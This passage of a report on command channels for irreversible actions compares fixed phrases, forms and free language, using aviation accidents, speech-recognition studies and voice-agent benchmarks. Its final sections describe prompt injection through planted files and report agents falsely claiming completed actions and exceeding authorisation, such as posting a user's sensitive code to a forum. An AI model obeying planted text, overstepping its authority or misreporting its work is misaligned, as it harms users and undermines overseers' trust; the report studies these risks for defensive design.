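The minimum height matters most for the design of a command channel. An instruction to descend to 400 feet was wrong on any reading of the chart, so a program could have rejected it without a record of what the controller had said. The program would have needed input that identified the number as an altitude and specified which approach it belonged to.

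### Forms, and how people misread them

A form supplies that information because each number sits in a named field. Controllers and pilots already use a similar system, called controller-pilot data link communications, mainly over oceans, where voice radio is often poor, and in some busy airspace. The controller picks a standard message from a menu and fills in the blanks, such as a height or a time. The pilot reads the message on a screen and replies with a standard answer such as "WILCO" ("will comply").

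Text removes the effects of accent and noise, prevents confusion between "2" and "to", and stays on the screen for the pilot to reread. But pilots still misread some messages, and conditional clearances are a known problem. These clear the aircraft to do something later, as in "AT 1530 CLIMB TO AND MAINTAIN FL350". A pilot who overlooks the time may climb at once, perhaps into the path of another aircraft, even though every field in the message was correct. The reply "WILCO" does not reveal the mistake, because the pilot presses the same button whether or not they saw the time.

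The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation standards, advises controllers to put an instruction to maintain the present height before a clearance to change height at a set time. A pilot who overlooks the time then sees two contradictory instructions and has a reason to reread the message.

When the receiver is a computer, the software can wait until 15:30 by itself. The risk is then a mistake by the operator filling in the form, who may overlook a preset value of "now" in the time field, or schedule a deletion for 02:00 without realising that the new backup finishes at 03:00.

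Structured commands can fail even when they are read correctly. In *Drone-Megaddon 2026* (Krishnan and Ting, 2026), two engineers revisit a system they built in 2014, in which an operator selected drones on a map and the software sent them short coded messages. When the operator sent several drones to one point, each received a valid command, but they would all head for the same coordinates and collide. To prevent this, the engineers shifted each drone's destination by a small random distance. The messages also lacked a checksum, a number that lets the receiver detect damaged data, so a corrupted message could pass for a genuine one if it fit the format.

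Agents also use structured forms, since a tool call has to fit a schema that lists the fields a tool accepts and the type of value allowed in each. The schema can reject a server number that does not exist, but not a valid number for the wrong server. When the schema requires a value that the user never gave, the model has to ask for it or make one up.

### What free language gains and where it moves the work

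Free language reduces the need for training, as the Boxer crews' demonstration suggested. It also lets operators make requests that nobody planned for, such as "Delete the backup from before the office move, unless the auditors still need it." Few designers would have included a field for that exception in a form.

The drawback of free language is that the interpreter has to choose the exact action. A small set of fixed commands can simplify that choice. In *Evaluating Voice Command Pipelines for Drone Control*, Simões, Rodrigues and colleagues (2024) recorded people saying six commands, such as "left" and "up", about 1,190 times in all. A program that matched the sound directly to one of the six directions was right 99% of the time and took 0.02 seconds. A speech recogniser followed by a language model was right 81% of the time and took 1.2 seconds.

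Simões and colleagues do not separate transcription errors from interpretation errors. Recognisers and language models have both improved greatly since then, so the gap would probably be smaller now. Their fixed system was also harder to extend with new commands.

Newer designs try to let people speak freely while restricting what the machine receives. A language model converts the person's words into a structured command, and ordinary software checks it before the machine acts. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Real-Time UAV Control* (2025) describes such a system for a small drone that takes orders in English, Arabic or a mixture of the two. The system uses one language model call to extract the actions and distances and another to write the program that flies the drone.

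If the speaker says only "ascend", the system supplies a height of half a metre. In another example, an Arabic sentence that translates as "Ascend two meters forward" becomes a structured command to move two metres up and two metres forward, although the speaker gave only one distance. That may be what the speaker wanted, but nothing in the command shows that the model had to interpret an ambiguous sentence.

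Fixed limits then apply to height, vertical speed and battery charge. If a command exceeds one, the system either warns the speaker or changes the command to a permitted one, for example by lowering the height. Reducing a climb from three metres to two and a half without a warning is reasonable for an indoor drone. For a deletion, the nearest permitted command could delete a different file, so the software should refuse and explain why.

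In tests in September and October 2025, GPT wrote unsafe code for 3% of commands, Gemini for 8% and DeepSeek for 15%. These models are now well out of date. The tests counted code as unsafe only if it broke the fixed limits, so a gentle flight in the wrong direction would have counted as safe, and testing newer models the same way would not fix this. All the commands came from four scenarios, and the trial was designed to show that the system was feasible, without large-scale statistical testing.

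Two proposals from 2026 give the model less freedom. One is *Human-Friendly Control of Drones and Drone Swarms Using Natural Language*, by De Cubber and Doroftei (2026) of Belgium's Royal Military Academy. In their design, an operator might say "send two drones to patrol the perimeter". The software converts this into a task type, a place and any limits the operator stated. It can choose only from task types the designers have defined in advance. It then divides the task among the drones and checks that they can do it, will keep apart and will stay out of no-fly areas. The operator sees a summary of the plan before the drones carry it out.

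De Cubber and Doroftei call their paper conceptual and report no tests. They want the software to avoid assumptions that the operator has not stated, but this is difficult. One of their own examples, "observe the area north of the building", does not give a distance or a duration, so the software has to ask for these or use a preset value. They leave better handling of ambiguity to future work.

Krishnan and Ting propose a similar translation layer for their older system. The operator first selects the drones by touch, so the model does not have to work out which ones the speaker means. The model then turns the spoken order into a sequence of the old coded messages, which the operator confirms before the software sends them. Because there are only a few kinds of message, someone investigating a mistake can find the exact message that caused it. This proposal also has no test results. The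 case for translating speech into structured commands therefore rests mostly on sound engineering reasons, and there is little evidence so far of how often the translation matches what the speaker meant.

### The backup command in all three designs

Suppose a company has twenty servers, and server fifteen holds two backups, dated 1 November and 30 November. The operator wants to delete the earlier one.

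With a fixed phraseology, the operator might have to say, "Server one five, backup one November, delete." "Old" is not in the vocabulary, so the operator has to find out the backup's date before speaking. Staff use "delete" only for the command and say "removal" in ordinary conversation. "Delete" comes last so that nothing happens if the operator breaks off halfway.

With free language, the operator says, "Delete the old backup on server fifteen," and the model must infer any missing details. With a form, the operator selects the server and the file from lists, then states whether to delete other copies and when.

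| What could go wrong | Fixed phrase | Free language | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fifteen" sounds like "fifty" | Single digits make the numbers sound different | The model receives whatever the recogniser wrote | The operator selects the server on screen |
| Two backups are old | The operator must give a date | The model chooses or asks | The operator selects one file |
| "Backup" could include its other copies | The phrase always means one file | The model decides | The operator fills in a separate field |
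| The operator wants the deletion to happen later | The phrase always means now | The model may understand "after tonight's backup" | The operator sets a time, but may overlook a preset one |
| The operator has the wrong server in mind | The error remains | The error remains, unless earlier messages reveal it | The error remains, unless the file list looks wrong |

Fixed phrases and forms remove most of the ambiguity by making the operator do more work. They also introduce errors, such as forgetting the phrase or clicking the line below the right one. People do not always keep to a phraseology either, and altitudes are given in three different ways on the Flying Tiger recording. Software can enforce a phraseology better than a busy controller can, by refusing any command that does not fit the pattern, but repeated refusals are dangerous when the speaker is short of time.

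When an operator gives an irreversible command in free language, the model can fill in the form and the operator can check it before pressing a separate button. But a form completed by a model looks just like one completed by a person, so the display should mark where each value came from. For example, if it shows that the operator said "fifteen" but the model chose "1 November", the operator knows to check the date most carefully.

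"Stop" should be a fixed word that works at any moment, whichever design the rest of the channel uses. An operator who sees the system deleting the wrong file has no time to fill in a form or discuss the problem with a model.

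## Getting the words right in speech recognition and radio

Fixed phrases and forms prevent much ambiguity, but a spoken command still depends on the right words arriving. The recogniser may transcribe words wrongly, and the radio or network may drop some of them.

### How a recogniser chooses its words

A speech recogniser divides the sound into short slices, measures the pitches in each slice, and searches for the words most likely to have produced them. The bilingual drone system in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Real-Time UAV Control* uses a standard formula for this search:

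Chosen words = the W for which P(X | W) × P(W) is largest

Here X is the measured sound and W is a possible transcript. P(X | W) is the probability of that sound if the person had said those words. P(W) is the probability of the words regardless of the sound, which the recogniser estimates from its training text.

Suppose an operator says "server fifteen" but doesn't pronounce the end of "fifteen" clearly. The recogniser estimates how well each word fits the sound, giving 0.6 for "fifteen" and 0.4 for "fifty". It also estimates how likely each word is to follow "server". Because "server fifty" was three times as common as "server fifteen" in the training text, this estimate is 0.25 for "fifteen" and 0.75 for "fifty". Multiplying the two estimates gives 0.15 for "fifteen" and 0.30 for "fifty", so the recogniser writes "fifty" even though "fifteen" fits the sound better. Many newer recognisers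 make both estimates inside one neural network, but they are still biased toward word sequences that resemble their training data.

In ordinary speech, favoring likely words prevents many errors. In January 2025 a reader of Language Log, a linguistics blog, complained about software that had written "polio" for "Politico", the news outlet. The linguist Mark Liberman replied that software can catch such errors, or at least should, because language models are meant to combine the evidence of the sound with knowledge of which words are likely. In a sentence about journalists, "Politico" is far more likely than "polio".

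Context helps much less with "Delete the old backup on server fifteen." The first six words make a number likely at the end, but they fit "fifty" just as well. Names are harder still, because many rarely appear in the training data and people pronounce them in different ways.

### Word errors and command errors

Developers usually measure a recogniser by its word error rate. They compare its transcript with a correct one, count the words it substituted, dropped or inserted, and divide by the number of words spoken. The measure gives every word the same weight. The command "Please delete the old backup on server fifteen" has eight words, so any single error gives a rate of 12.5%.

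| Transcript | Error | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| "Delete the old backup on server fifteen" | "Please" is missing | The right file goes |
| "Please delete the old backup on server fifty" | "Fifty" for "fifteen" | A file on the wrong server goes, if server fifty exists |
| "Please delete the old backups on server fifteen" | "Backups" for "backup" | Several files may go |
| "Please delete the gold backup on server fifteen" | "Gold" for "old" | The command fails, unless a backup has that name |

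The command error rate is the share of commands in which the action, target or value comes out wrong. If an operator gives eight commands of eight words each and the only error is a "fifty" in one command's value, the word error rate is one in 64, or 1.6%, but the command error rate is one in eight, or 12.5%.

Designers have to measure the command error rate by counting wrong commands, because they cannot calculate it from the word error rate. If errors fell on words at random, a recogniser with a 2% word error rate would transcribe 85% of eight-word commands perfectly, and one with a 10% rate only 43%. In practice errors cluster. Several may fall in one badly recorded command, which leaves more of the others intact, or they may fall mostly on numbers and names, which makes each error more harmful.

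### Street names

The clearest evidence of this problem comes from street names. In *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That*, Zhou, Bartelds and colleagues (2026) asked 78 people in the United States to record themselves saying "I'm on" followed by the name of a San Francisco boulevard, for 29 names each. Fifteen speech models from OpenAI, Deepgram, Google and Microsoft got an average of 44% of the names wrong, even though the researchers accepted spellings that sounded the same, such as "Caesar Chavez" for "Cesar Chavez".

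The average includes some very small models that few designers would choose for serious work. Whisper-Large, the largest OpenAI model tested, got 27% of the names wrong. Its word error rate on the same recordings was only 14%, partly because "I'm on" is easy to transcribe and makes up much of each sentence. The Whisper family dates from 2022, and the best current recognisers probably get more names right, but a low word error rate would not prove that they do.

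Accuracy also varied with the speaker's primary language. Everyone in the study spoke and read English, but the models got 64% of names right for people whose only primary language was English and 46% for people whose primary languages did not include English. These groups were small, with 19 and 10 people.

To measure the effect of the errors, Zhou and colleagues looked up each transcript from a smaller Whisper model in Google Maps. The place it returned was on average 1.26 miles by road from the intended one for the English speakers and 2.4 miles for the others. The map service found no location for 212 transcripts, which the researchers left out of the averages. A taxi dispatcher would know to ask again after one of those failures, which would make them safer than errors that send the car to a real but unintended place.

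More context barely helped. Telling the models that the user was about to give an address made them more likely to write a street name, but often still the wrong one. Even when the researchers listed all 29 possible names in the prompt, the models that accept prompts averaged only 76% accuracy.

### Recognition in air traffic control and military use

Air traffic control has a strict phraseology, which should make recognition easier, but the speech is fast and the radio is noisy. Wüstenbecker, Ohneiser and Kleinert (2026), in *Can YouTube Stream Recordings Improve Speech Recognition for Air Traffic Control?*, put the speaking rate at about six words a second, compared with four in conversation. They collected more than 2,000 hours of videos in which hobbyists play air traffic controller on simulation networks, and used the speech to train a small recogniser. *ATCCaps* (2026) tested a version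 of Whisper fine-tuned on air traffic speech.

*In-Vehicle Speech Recognition for Voice-Driven UAV Control* (2023) describes a system built in South Korea for pilots who command military drones from their own aircraft. Its designers consulted military aviation officials and settled on commands of one to five words, from a vocabulary of about 400. The pilot calls a drone by name, such as "Alpha", and then gives it an order.

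| Speech | Recogniser | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated air traffic control, controllers | Three recognisers combined, 2026 | 10.2% word error rate |
| Simulated air traffic control, pilots | Three recognisers combined, 2026 | 18.3% word error rate |
| Real air traffic radio | One small recogniser, 2026 | 21.1% word error rate |
| Air traffic recordings in ATCCaps | Specially trained Whisper, 2026 | 14.9% word error rate |
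| Air traffic recordings from Czech airspace | Specially trained Whisper, 2026 | 20.0% word error rate |
| Drone orders of two to five words, in a simulation | Small-vocabulary recogniser, 2023 | 98.4% recognised |
| Short drone orders in English and Arabic | Two small recognisers, 2025 | About 95% recognised |

The rows are not directly comparable, since the recordings and measures differ, but the short orders from a small vocabulary clearly did best. Noise matters too. *ASTRA* (2026) cites a recogniser from 2024 with a word error rate of 1.19% on simulated air traffic speech and 16.74% on real radio. (It also gives 16.74% for an untrained model on the simulated speech, so one of these figures may be a copying error.)

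Word error rates can also make a recogniser look worse than it is. Wüstenbecker and colleagues report that general-purpose models have word error rates above 90% on air traffic speech without special training. Formatting may account for part of this, because these models write numbers as numerals, while air traffic transcripts spell out each digit. A transcript with "15" instead of "one five" is scored as wrong, but software could easily carry out the right command from it.

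The errors that remain after special training are often serious. In ATCCaps, many were in place names and in long call signs, which identify the aircraft. If the call sign is wrong, a correctly transcribed instruction can go to the wrong crew.

The Korean result of 98.4% came from a simulation, which leaves out much of what makes military speech hard to recognize. An oxygen mask muffles the voice and adds breathing noise, and people under stress tend to speak faster and at a higher pitch. A buyer should ask for command error rates from people wearing the actual equipment, at a stated noise level and under a realistic workload.

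### Invented words and missing endings

Recognisers sometimes write words when nobody has spoken. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), which classifies the errors of dictation software, counts text as invented if it was written for a clip without speech, or if it is a short stock phrase that replaces everything the person said. The formula above suggests how this can happen. Silence or engine noise gives little evidence for any particular words, so the choice depends almost entirely on which words are common.

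Wüstenbecker and colleagues warn that a recogniser with special training in air traffic speech may invent words when it receives ordinary talk. A recogniser trained only on server commands could similarly turn a cough or the hum of a fan into a command such as "delete". A push-to-talk button makes this less likely, as does a filter that discards quiet sound. The bilingual drone system has a filter that passes a slice of sound to the recogniser only if its energy exceeds a set level, though a loud fan would still get through.

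The same classification includes transcripts that are missing the last three or more words. This is especially dangerous when a command ends with a condition. If the operator says, "Delete the old backup on server fifteen after tonight's copy finishes," and the transcript omits the last four words, the rest is still a complete and valid order to delete the backup now. In the voice trials on the BAC 1-11 airliner, pilots said "enter" after a radio frequency. A required closing word like this also shows that the end of the message arrived, and the software can refuse any command without it.

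### Speaking and typing to an agent

The best comparison of spoken and typed requests is *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), which gives language-model agents the same customer-service tasks in both forms. Its 278 tasks, adapted from an existing test of typed agents, involve shops, airlines and phone companies. An agent passes if it leaves the company's database in the right state and gives the caller the required information.

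GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks when it worked with typed text. Voice agents from Google, OpenAI and xAI completed 31% to 51% when the callers had American accents and quiet lines, and 26% to 38% when the researchers added noise, other accents and interruptions. All the callers' voices were computer-generated.

Much of this gap comes from comparing different models. GPT-5 could reason at length before answering, whereas a voice agent has to reply within about a second. GPT-4.1, an older text model that does not reason this way, completed 54% of tasks, only three points more than the best voice agent on a clear line. In the shopping tasks, it scored 76% and OpenAI's voice agent scored 71%. On phone-company tasks, xAI's voice agent beat it by 58% to 34%. Speech therefore lowers performance, but the test cannot fully separate this effect from that of having to answer quickly.

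The tests with added noise, accents and interruptions are more informative because they compare each voice agent with itself. In the shopping tasks, accents lowered the average score by 10 points, interruptions and other conversational disturbances by 7, and noise by 4. Accents lowered the score of xAI's agent by 18 points but Google's by only one, a difference that a designer would miss by looking only at an average or by testing with speakers who all sound alike.

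Ray and colleagues also examined 91 failed runs. Of these, 43 came from tasks that text models completed but most of the voice agents failed even on a clear line. The other 48 came from tasks that most of the voice agents completed on a clear line but not under the harder conditions. The researchers attributed 29 of the 91 failures to the agent's faulty logic and 26 to transcription errors. The most common obstacle was the login, where agents got names and email addresses wrong even after the caller spelled them out.

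A failed login prevents any later actions, so these failure rates overstate how often an agent would do something harmful. In one of the worse failures, an agent told the caller, "I've updated your shipping address," without having made any tool call. If an agent falsely said it had cancelled a deletion, the operator would stop trying to prevent it. The confirmation should therefore come from the server's own record.

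The voice agents tested in *τ-Voice* date from December 2025 to February 2026. By November 2026, *μ-Bench* (2026) was testing newer ones, including GPT-Realtime-2, Gemini 3.8 Live and Grok Voice 3.0, so the *τ-Voice* scores no longer describe the best agents available. Unlike *τ-Voice*, *μ-Bench* measures how agents handle several users at once.

Many of these agents process sound directly, without first transcribing it. This may preserve information that text would lose, such as hesitation, but it also means ordinary software cannot check the words before the model interprets them. If such an agent can delete files, the harness can check only the tool call.

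### When part of a radio message disappears

Human listeners face the same problem when a radio drops words. Controllers and pilots share aviation frequencies, and when two people transmit at once, one or both messages may arrive garbled or not at all. At Tenerife in 1977, overlapping messages produced a shrill noise in the KLM cockpit, so the crew at least knew that something had gone wrong. Often nobody knows that a message was lost, because a person who is transmitting cannot hear what the others miss. AIN's *NTSB DC Midair Hearing Panel 3 Covers Frequency Issues* (2025) reports that a controller has no way to tell that someone has blocked a message.

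On 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter with three people on board struck a passenger jet carrying 64 near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing everyone on both aircraft. NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the American investigators' final report, uses recordings made in the tower and in both aircraft to reconstruct the messages sent shortly before the collision.

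One controller was handling both the helicopters and the airliners, but on separate frequencies, so each crew could hear him but not the other crew. About two minutes before the collision, he told the helicopter crew that the jet was circling to runway 33. The helicopter's recording of the message lacks the word "circling", which would have been a clue that the jet was about to cross the river in front of them. The instructor pilot replied that he had the traffic in sight and asked for visual separation, meaning his crew would keep clear of the jet by watching it. The controller agreed.

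Twenty seconds before the collision, the controller asked the helicopter crew whether they had the jet in sight. Three seconds later he told the helicopter, PAT two five, to pass behind the jet, a CRJ. His words were "PAT two five pass behind that C-R-J." As he spoke, someone in the helicopter pressed the transmit switch for 0.8 seconds, which blocked "two five pass behind that". According to the slides NTSB (2026) investigators presented to their board, the crew heard only "PAT…CRJ", and the controller did not know part of his message was missing.

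Without the words "pass behind", the controller's message would have sounded like a repeat of the earlier question. The instructor repeated that he had an aircraft in sight and asked for visual separation, and the controller approved it. The exchange seemed to make sense to both of them. The only sign of trouble was that the instructor's reply did not include "pass behind".

According to the investigators, the probable causes of the accident were the Federal Aviation Administration's decision to place a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path, its failure to review such routes and act on warnings, and a system that relied too much on pilots seeing and avoiding each other. The investigators also blamed the helicopter crew's failure to keep visual separation, the tower team's heavy workload, and the Army's failure to tell its pilots about altimeter errors. The crew's altimeter probably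 read about 100 feet too low on a route with a ceiling of 200 feet. These findings do not show that 0.8 seconds of radio caused the accident.

The investigators list the lost words, "pass behind", further down, among the factors that probably strengthened a false expectation. Only 5% to 7% of jets arriving from the south used runway 33, and several other jets were approaching the main runway at the time. They think the instructor had picked out one of those. If he had heard "pass behind", he might have realised his mistake, or he might have planned to pass behind the wrong jet.

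The board recommended technology that alerts controllers or crews when transmissions block each other. In 1994, the FAA issued a standard for equipment to prevent such overlaps, but it approved only one manufacturer's design, and in 2012 it proposed cancelling the standard for lack of interest. It withdrew that proposal in July 2025, citing the accident.

In a later incident in the Washington area, an entire radio message failed to reach the controller. Fox 5 DC's *NTSB report details radio issue before Marine One, jet loss of separation* explains that a helicopter carrying the president must call the airport tower three minutes before it departs so the tower can stop other departures. According to the preliminary report, the crew tried at least twice but could not get through. The controller, who had heard nothing, cleared a passenger jet to take off.

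Under that rule, silence meant that departures could continue, whether the sky was clear or the radio was broken. A command channel for irreversible actions should treat silence as an instruction not to act. If the microphone fails, "Delete the backup at midnight unless I say stop" deletes the backup even if the user tried to stop it, whereas "Delete it at midnight if I confirm" leaves it in place.

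Digital links also lose pieces of speech, but the receiver can detect the loss if the sender numbers each piece. The software should then reject any command with a gap. Otherwise the recogniser may join the surviving words into a fluent sentence with no sign that anything is missing.

### What the remedies achieve

The oldest remedy is spelling out, as pilots do with "one five" or "Bravo". In *τ-Voice*, every agent had instructions to ask callers to spell names, email addresses and reference numbers letter by letter. Many logins still failed, so spelling cannot be the only safeguard. The test doesn't show how many more would have failed without the instructions, since every agent had them. Pilots' code words would probably work better than plain letters, but they require some training. If the company controls the names, it can also avoid the problem by calling its servers "Harbour" and "Copper"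 instead of fifteen and fifty.

Speech recognition can become much more accurate when the system accepts only permitted commands. The Korean drone system keeps several candidates for each word and accepts only sequences that form a permitted command. In one example, the best match for each word gave "report route altitude", which is not a command. Replacing "route" with the second candidate, "loiter", gave "report loiter altitude", which was the pilot's order. This method and a further check on meaning together reduced the error rate by about 65%.

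The list of street names in the study by Zhou and colleagues helped less, perhaps because it was only a prompt and the models could still output something else. A strict list can also cause errors. If a company has servers one to twenty, the list correctly rules out "fifty" when the operator says "fifteen". But if the operator mistakenly asks for server thirty, a recogniser that must choose from the list may write "thirteen", and a command that would have failed harmlessly now names a real server. The list therefore needs a "none of these" option, and the software should ask again whenever that option fits the sound best.

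Another way to use the same knowledge is to train the speech recognizer further on the relevant names. Zhou and colleagues generated fewer than 1,000 artificial recordings of the street names in voices from 16 languages, and used them to train a small Whisper model. Its accuracy on real speakers rose by a relative 60% for people with English among several primary languages, and more than doubled for people without English as a primary language. When the artificial recordings contained other street names, overall accuracy rose only from about 40% to 46%. A company that adds a server would need to repeat the training with the server's name.

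A confidence threshold makes the software ask again when the recogniser's score for its transcript is too low. The bilingual drone system uses such scores to help choose between its English and Arabic transcripts. Its accuracy of about 95% is for recognition as a whole, so it does not show how much the scores help. The scores also have a built-in weakness because a common wrong word can score higher than a rare right one, as "fifty" did in the earlier calculation.

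A high threshold catches more errors but also rejects more good commands, and a pilot on final approach cannot keep repeating an order for the landing gear. For the server, the designer could require a high score for "delete" and "fifteen" and ignore the score for "please". The designer has to set these thresholds by testing the software on recordings of real operators and counting the wrong commands it accepts and the good ones it rejects.

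A second recogniser can catch errors that the first one makes with confidence. Wüstenbecker and colleagues gave each recording to three recognisers and had a language model combine the transcripts. The combined transcripts had 37% fewer word errors than those from the best single recogniser. However, a combined transcript is still a best guess, and it does not show where the recognisers disagreed.

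For an irreversible command, disagreement between the recognisers is more useful. If one recogniser writes "fifteen" and another writes "fifty", the software should ask which server the operator means. Agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a mumbled word is hard for every recogniser, and systems trained on similar recordings tend to make the same mistakes. Two of the three recognisers in this experiment were versions of Whisper. A designer should choose recognisers with different origins and measure how often they agree on the wrong number.

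## Checking that the words are a command from someone entitled to give it

A speech recogniser can transcribe every word correctly even when nobody has given an order. Someone in the server room might say "Delete the old backup on server fifteen" while reading yesterday's ticket aloud, rehearsing for an emergency, or telling a colleague about another company's problem. The speaker might also be a visitor with no right to delete anything. The transcript would be the same in every case, so the software needs other evidence that the words are an order, that the order is for this machine, and that the speaker may give it.

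### "Number one" at Haneda

On 2 January 2024, an Airbus A350 landing at Haneda Airport in Tokyo hit a Japan Coast Guard aircraft standing on the runway. All 379 people on the airliner escaped, but five of the six people on the Coast Guard aircraft died. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Interim Report* (2024) describes how the Coast Guard captain came to believe he had permission to be on the runway.

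The Coast Guard crew were about to fly relief supplies to Niigata after an earthquake. At 17:45:14 the tower controller told them, "Number one, taxi to holding point C5." A holding point is where aircraft on a taxiway stop before entering the runway. "Number one" meant that they were first in the queue for takeoff, which did not include aircraft about to land. The controller had cleared the A350 to land 18 seconds earlier.

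The crew repeated the message, and the controller checked that they had it right. But the captain told investigators he remembered hearing "Runway 34R, line up and wait, you are Number one." "Line up and wait" permits a crew to enter the runway. The controller planned to say it only after the A350 had gone by, but the pilots repeated it as they passed the holding point. Their aircraft then stood on the centre line for about 40 seconds until the A350 hit it.

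The captain had reasons to expect permission. Other aircraft were heading for a taxiway at the end of the runway, while his crew had a closer one, and he thought the controllers were giving the relief flight priority. But the controller had decided that the flight needed no priority and was fitting it in between two landings. The crew had also probably not heard the A350's landing clearance, because they first called on the tower's frequency 14 seconds after the controller gave it.

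Japanese procedures prescribed a phrase for telling pilots their place in the landing sequence, but none for the take-off sequence. A clearer phrase, such as "first to depart after the landing aircraft", might have prevented the mistake. This isn't certain, because the procedures already had a separate phrase for entering the runway, and the captain remembered hearing that phrase.

*SCOPE* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites Haneda as a reason to build software that compares pilots' readbacks with the controller's instructions. In this exchange the readback matched the instruction, so such software would not have caught the mistake, which became visible only when the aircraft moved.

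A system that tracked aircraft at Haneda turned the runway yellow on the controllers' screens 67 seconds before the collision, but it made no sound, and controllers distrusted it because it often gave false warnings. Airways reports that the board's second interim report, published in December 2025, also covers this missed warning. A colleague at the radar facility noticed the Coast Guard aircraft on a screen and, 15 seconds before the collision, asked the tower what was happening with the A350. The tower controller could see the A350 approaching normally and did not understand why the colleague was asking.

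The airport also had stop bars, rows of lights across the taxiways that are lit to stop crews from entering the runway, but they were out of service for renewal. They would probably have been off anyway, because the rules had controllers use them only when visibility was at or below 600 metres or likely to worsen, and that evening it was at least 10 kilometres. A lit stop bar would have given the crew a signal that did not depend on what they remembered hearing. The investigators are also examining why neither the controllers nor the A350's crew noticed the aircraft on the runway, so the misunderstanding is only part of the explanation.

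### A drill taken as real in Hawaii

On 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii showed a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) gives the preliminary findings of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American regulator that investigated the alert.

A night supervisor at the state's emergency management agency decided to hold an unannounced drill at the change of shift. The night supervisor told the incoming day supervisor, who thought the drill was only for the officers going off duty and so was not in place to oversee those coming on. At 8:05 the night supervisor phoned the day shift, pretending to be the US military's Pacific Command, and played a recording. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but in between it said "this is not a drill", a sentence from the script for a real attack.

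Three officers received the call on a speakerphone. The one at the alert terminal later reported hearing "this is not a drill" but not "exercise". That officer chose the live-alert template from a menu that also contained tests, then clicked "yes" when the software displayed "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?"

Wiley criticised this prompt because it had the same wording for tests and live alerts and did not show the message again. A better prompt would help an officer who had picked the wrong template by accident. But if this officer believed that a missile was coming, they meant to send the live alert and would have confirmed it even if the prompt had shown its full text. When Wiley spoke, the officer had refused an interview and investigators could not fully judge the officer's account. The final report accepted it, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final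 report on false missile alert cites human error*.

A second person would have been a better safeguard in this case. Other officers in the room had heard "exercise" and knew it was a drill, but the agency's rules let one person send the alert alone. The agency has since required two officers to sign in and validate every alert and test.

Calling the supposed source back would also have exposed the mistake. Pacific Command knew there was no launch, and the agency's director spoke to it three minutes after the alert went out. But in a real attack, a three-minute delay could lead to deaths. An agency that wants this check needs a direct line that is always staffed, and a rule for what to do if a call goes unanswered.

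The drill's spoken marker failed because one listener missed it at the start and end of the message and heard a contradictory sentence in between. The FCC later advised leaving "This is not a drill" out of tests, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Botched missile alert inspires broad FCC recommendations*. Wiley also found that other agencies commonly kept tests and live alerts in separate applications or behind separate log-ins, and that other alert software used colours or watermarks to tell them apart.

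The safest drill for the server uses an account that cannot reach live data. If an operator in training says "Delete the old backup" and everyone forgets to say "exercise", the command still cannot delete the real backup. But an operator who mistakes the live system for the test system may speak more carelessly, so the screen should always show which system will receive the command.

### Orders meant for somebody else

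Controllers start each message with the aircraft's call sign, but people still confuse call signs. In *An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications*, Cardosi (1993) found 29 call-sign mix-ups among 3,576 clearances on tapes from American control centres. Pilots or controllers corrected only 39% of them, leaving about one uncorrected mix-up for every 200 clearances. When a mix-up goes uncorrected, the wrong crew may follow the instruction while the right crew does nothing.

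Server names that sound different, such as "Harbour" and "Copper", reduce this risk too, especially if the software requires the name at the start of each dangerous command. Typing does not remove the risk, because operators often have several windows open and can type a command meant for a test server into the live server's window.

A machine that listens all the time must also determine whether anyone is addressing it. Most voice assistants wait for a wake word such as "Alexa". A small recogniser continuously scores incoming sound and opens the channel when the score passes a threshold. As with confidence scores, a lower threshold lets more mistakes through.

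Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020), in *When Speakers Are All Ears*, measured how often popular smart speakers activate by mistake by playing 134 hours of television programmes near them twice. They observed up to 0.95 false activations an hour, or 1.43 for every 10,000 words. At that hourly rate, a speaker in a busy control room would activate by mistake seven or eight times in an eight-hour shift. Newer devices may do better than the ones tested, which are now old. But the rate depends heavily on what people nearby are saying, so a designer should measure it in the room where the system will work.

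An assistant that wakes by mistake does no harm unless it then hears a command. This can happen even when the assistant asks for confirmation. In May 2018, Amazon explained how an Echo speaker had sent a recording of a private conversation in Portland, Oregon, to one of the family's contacts. The speaker had mistaken a word for "Alexa" and later words for a request to send a message. It asked aloud who should receive the message, matched some of the conversation to a name in the contact list, asked whether the name was right, and mistook another word for "right".

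Background talk could pass every one of those checks, just as it could pass the spoken "execute" check on the BAC 1-11. A push-to-talk button keeps out most background talk, but it doesn't show that the words are an order. An operator may hold the button to ask a colleague on the same channel whether to delete the old backup, so the software should also require a fixed command pattern before it prepares a deletion.

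### Instructions found in documents

An agent reads the operator's request as text, just as it reads files, emails and web pages. Suppose that, while looking for old backups, it opens a maintenance note with instructions for staff to remove every backup before the office move. The note may be a year old and addressed to somebody else, or an outsider may have planted it. The operator did not give that order, but the agent may treat it as part of the job. Security researchers call such planted text prompt injection.

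Planted text can order an act directly, or it can pose as a policy or approval and change what the agent treats as allowed by its user. The harness can label each piece of text with its source so that the model can tell the operator's words from a file's contents, but the model still has to interpret the labels correctly. A stronger rule is that nothing the agent reads while working can add to its permissions. The maintenance note could then still mislead the agent about what to do, but the server would refuse the deletion.

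### Agents that read permission into a request

An agent can exceed its authority without any planted text. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina, measured how often this happens. The researchers built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases. For each task, they wrote down the user's instruction, what would count as finishing the task, and particular acts that the user had not authorised.

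In one task, the user lets the agent diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. One agent posted sensitive code on the forum under the user's name and then reported the correct fix. An ordinary test would count this as a success because the agent solved the problem.

The researchers ran every task with four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, for 6,864 runs in total. Agents did something unauthorised in 19.2% of them. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness. It also varied by harness. GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authority in 13.5% of runs in OpenAI's harness but 18.9% in Anthropic's.

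| Comparison | Runs with an unauthorised act |
|---|---|
| Ordinary pressure, against planted malicious text | 23.5% against 17.6% |
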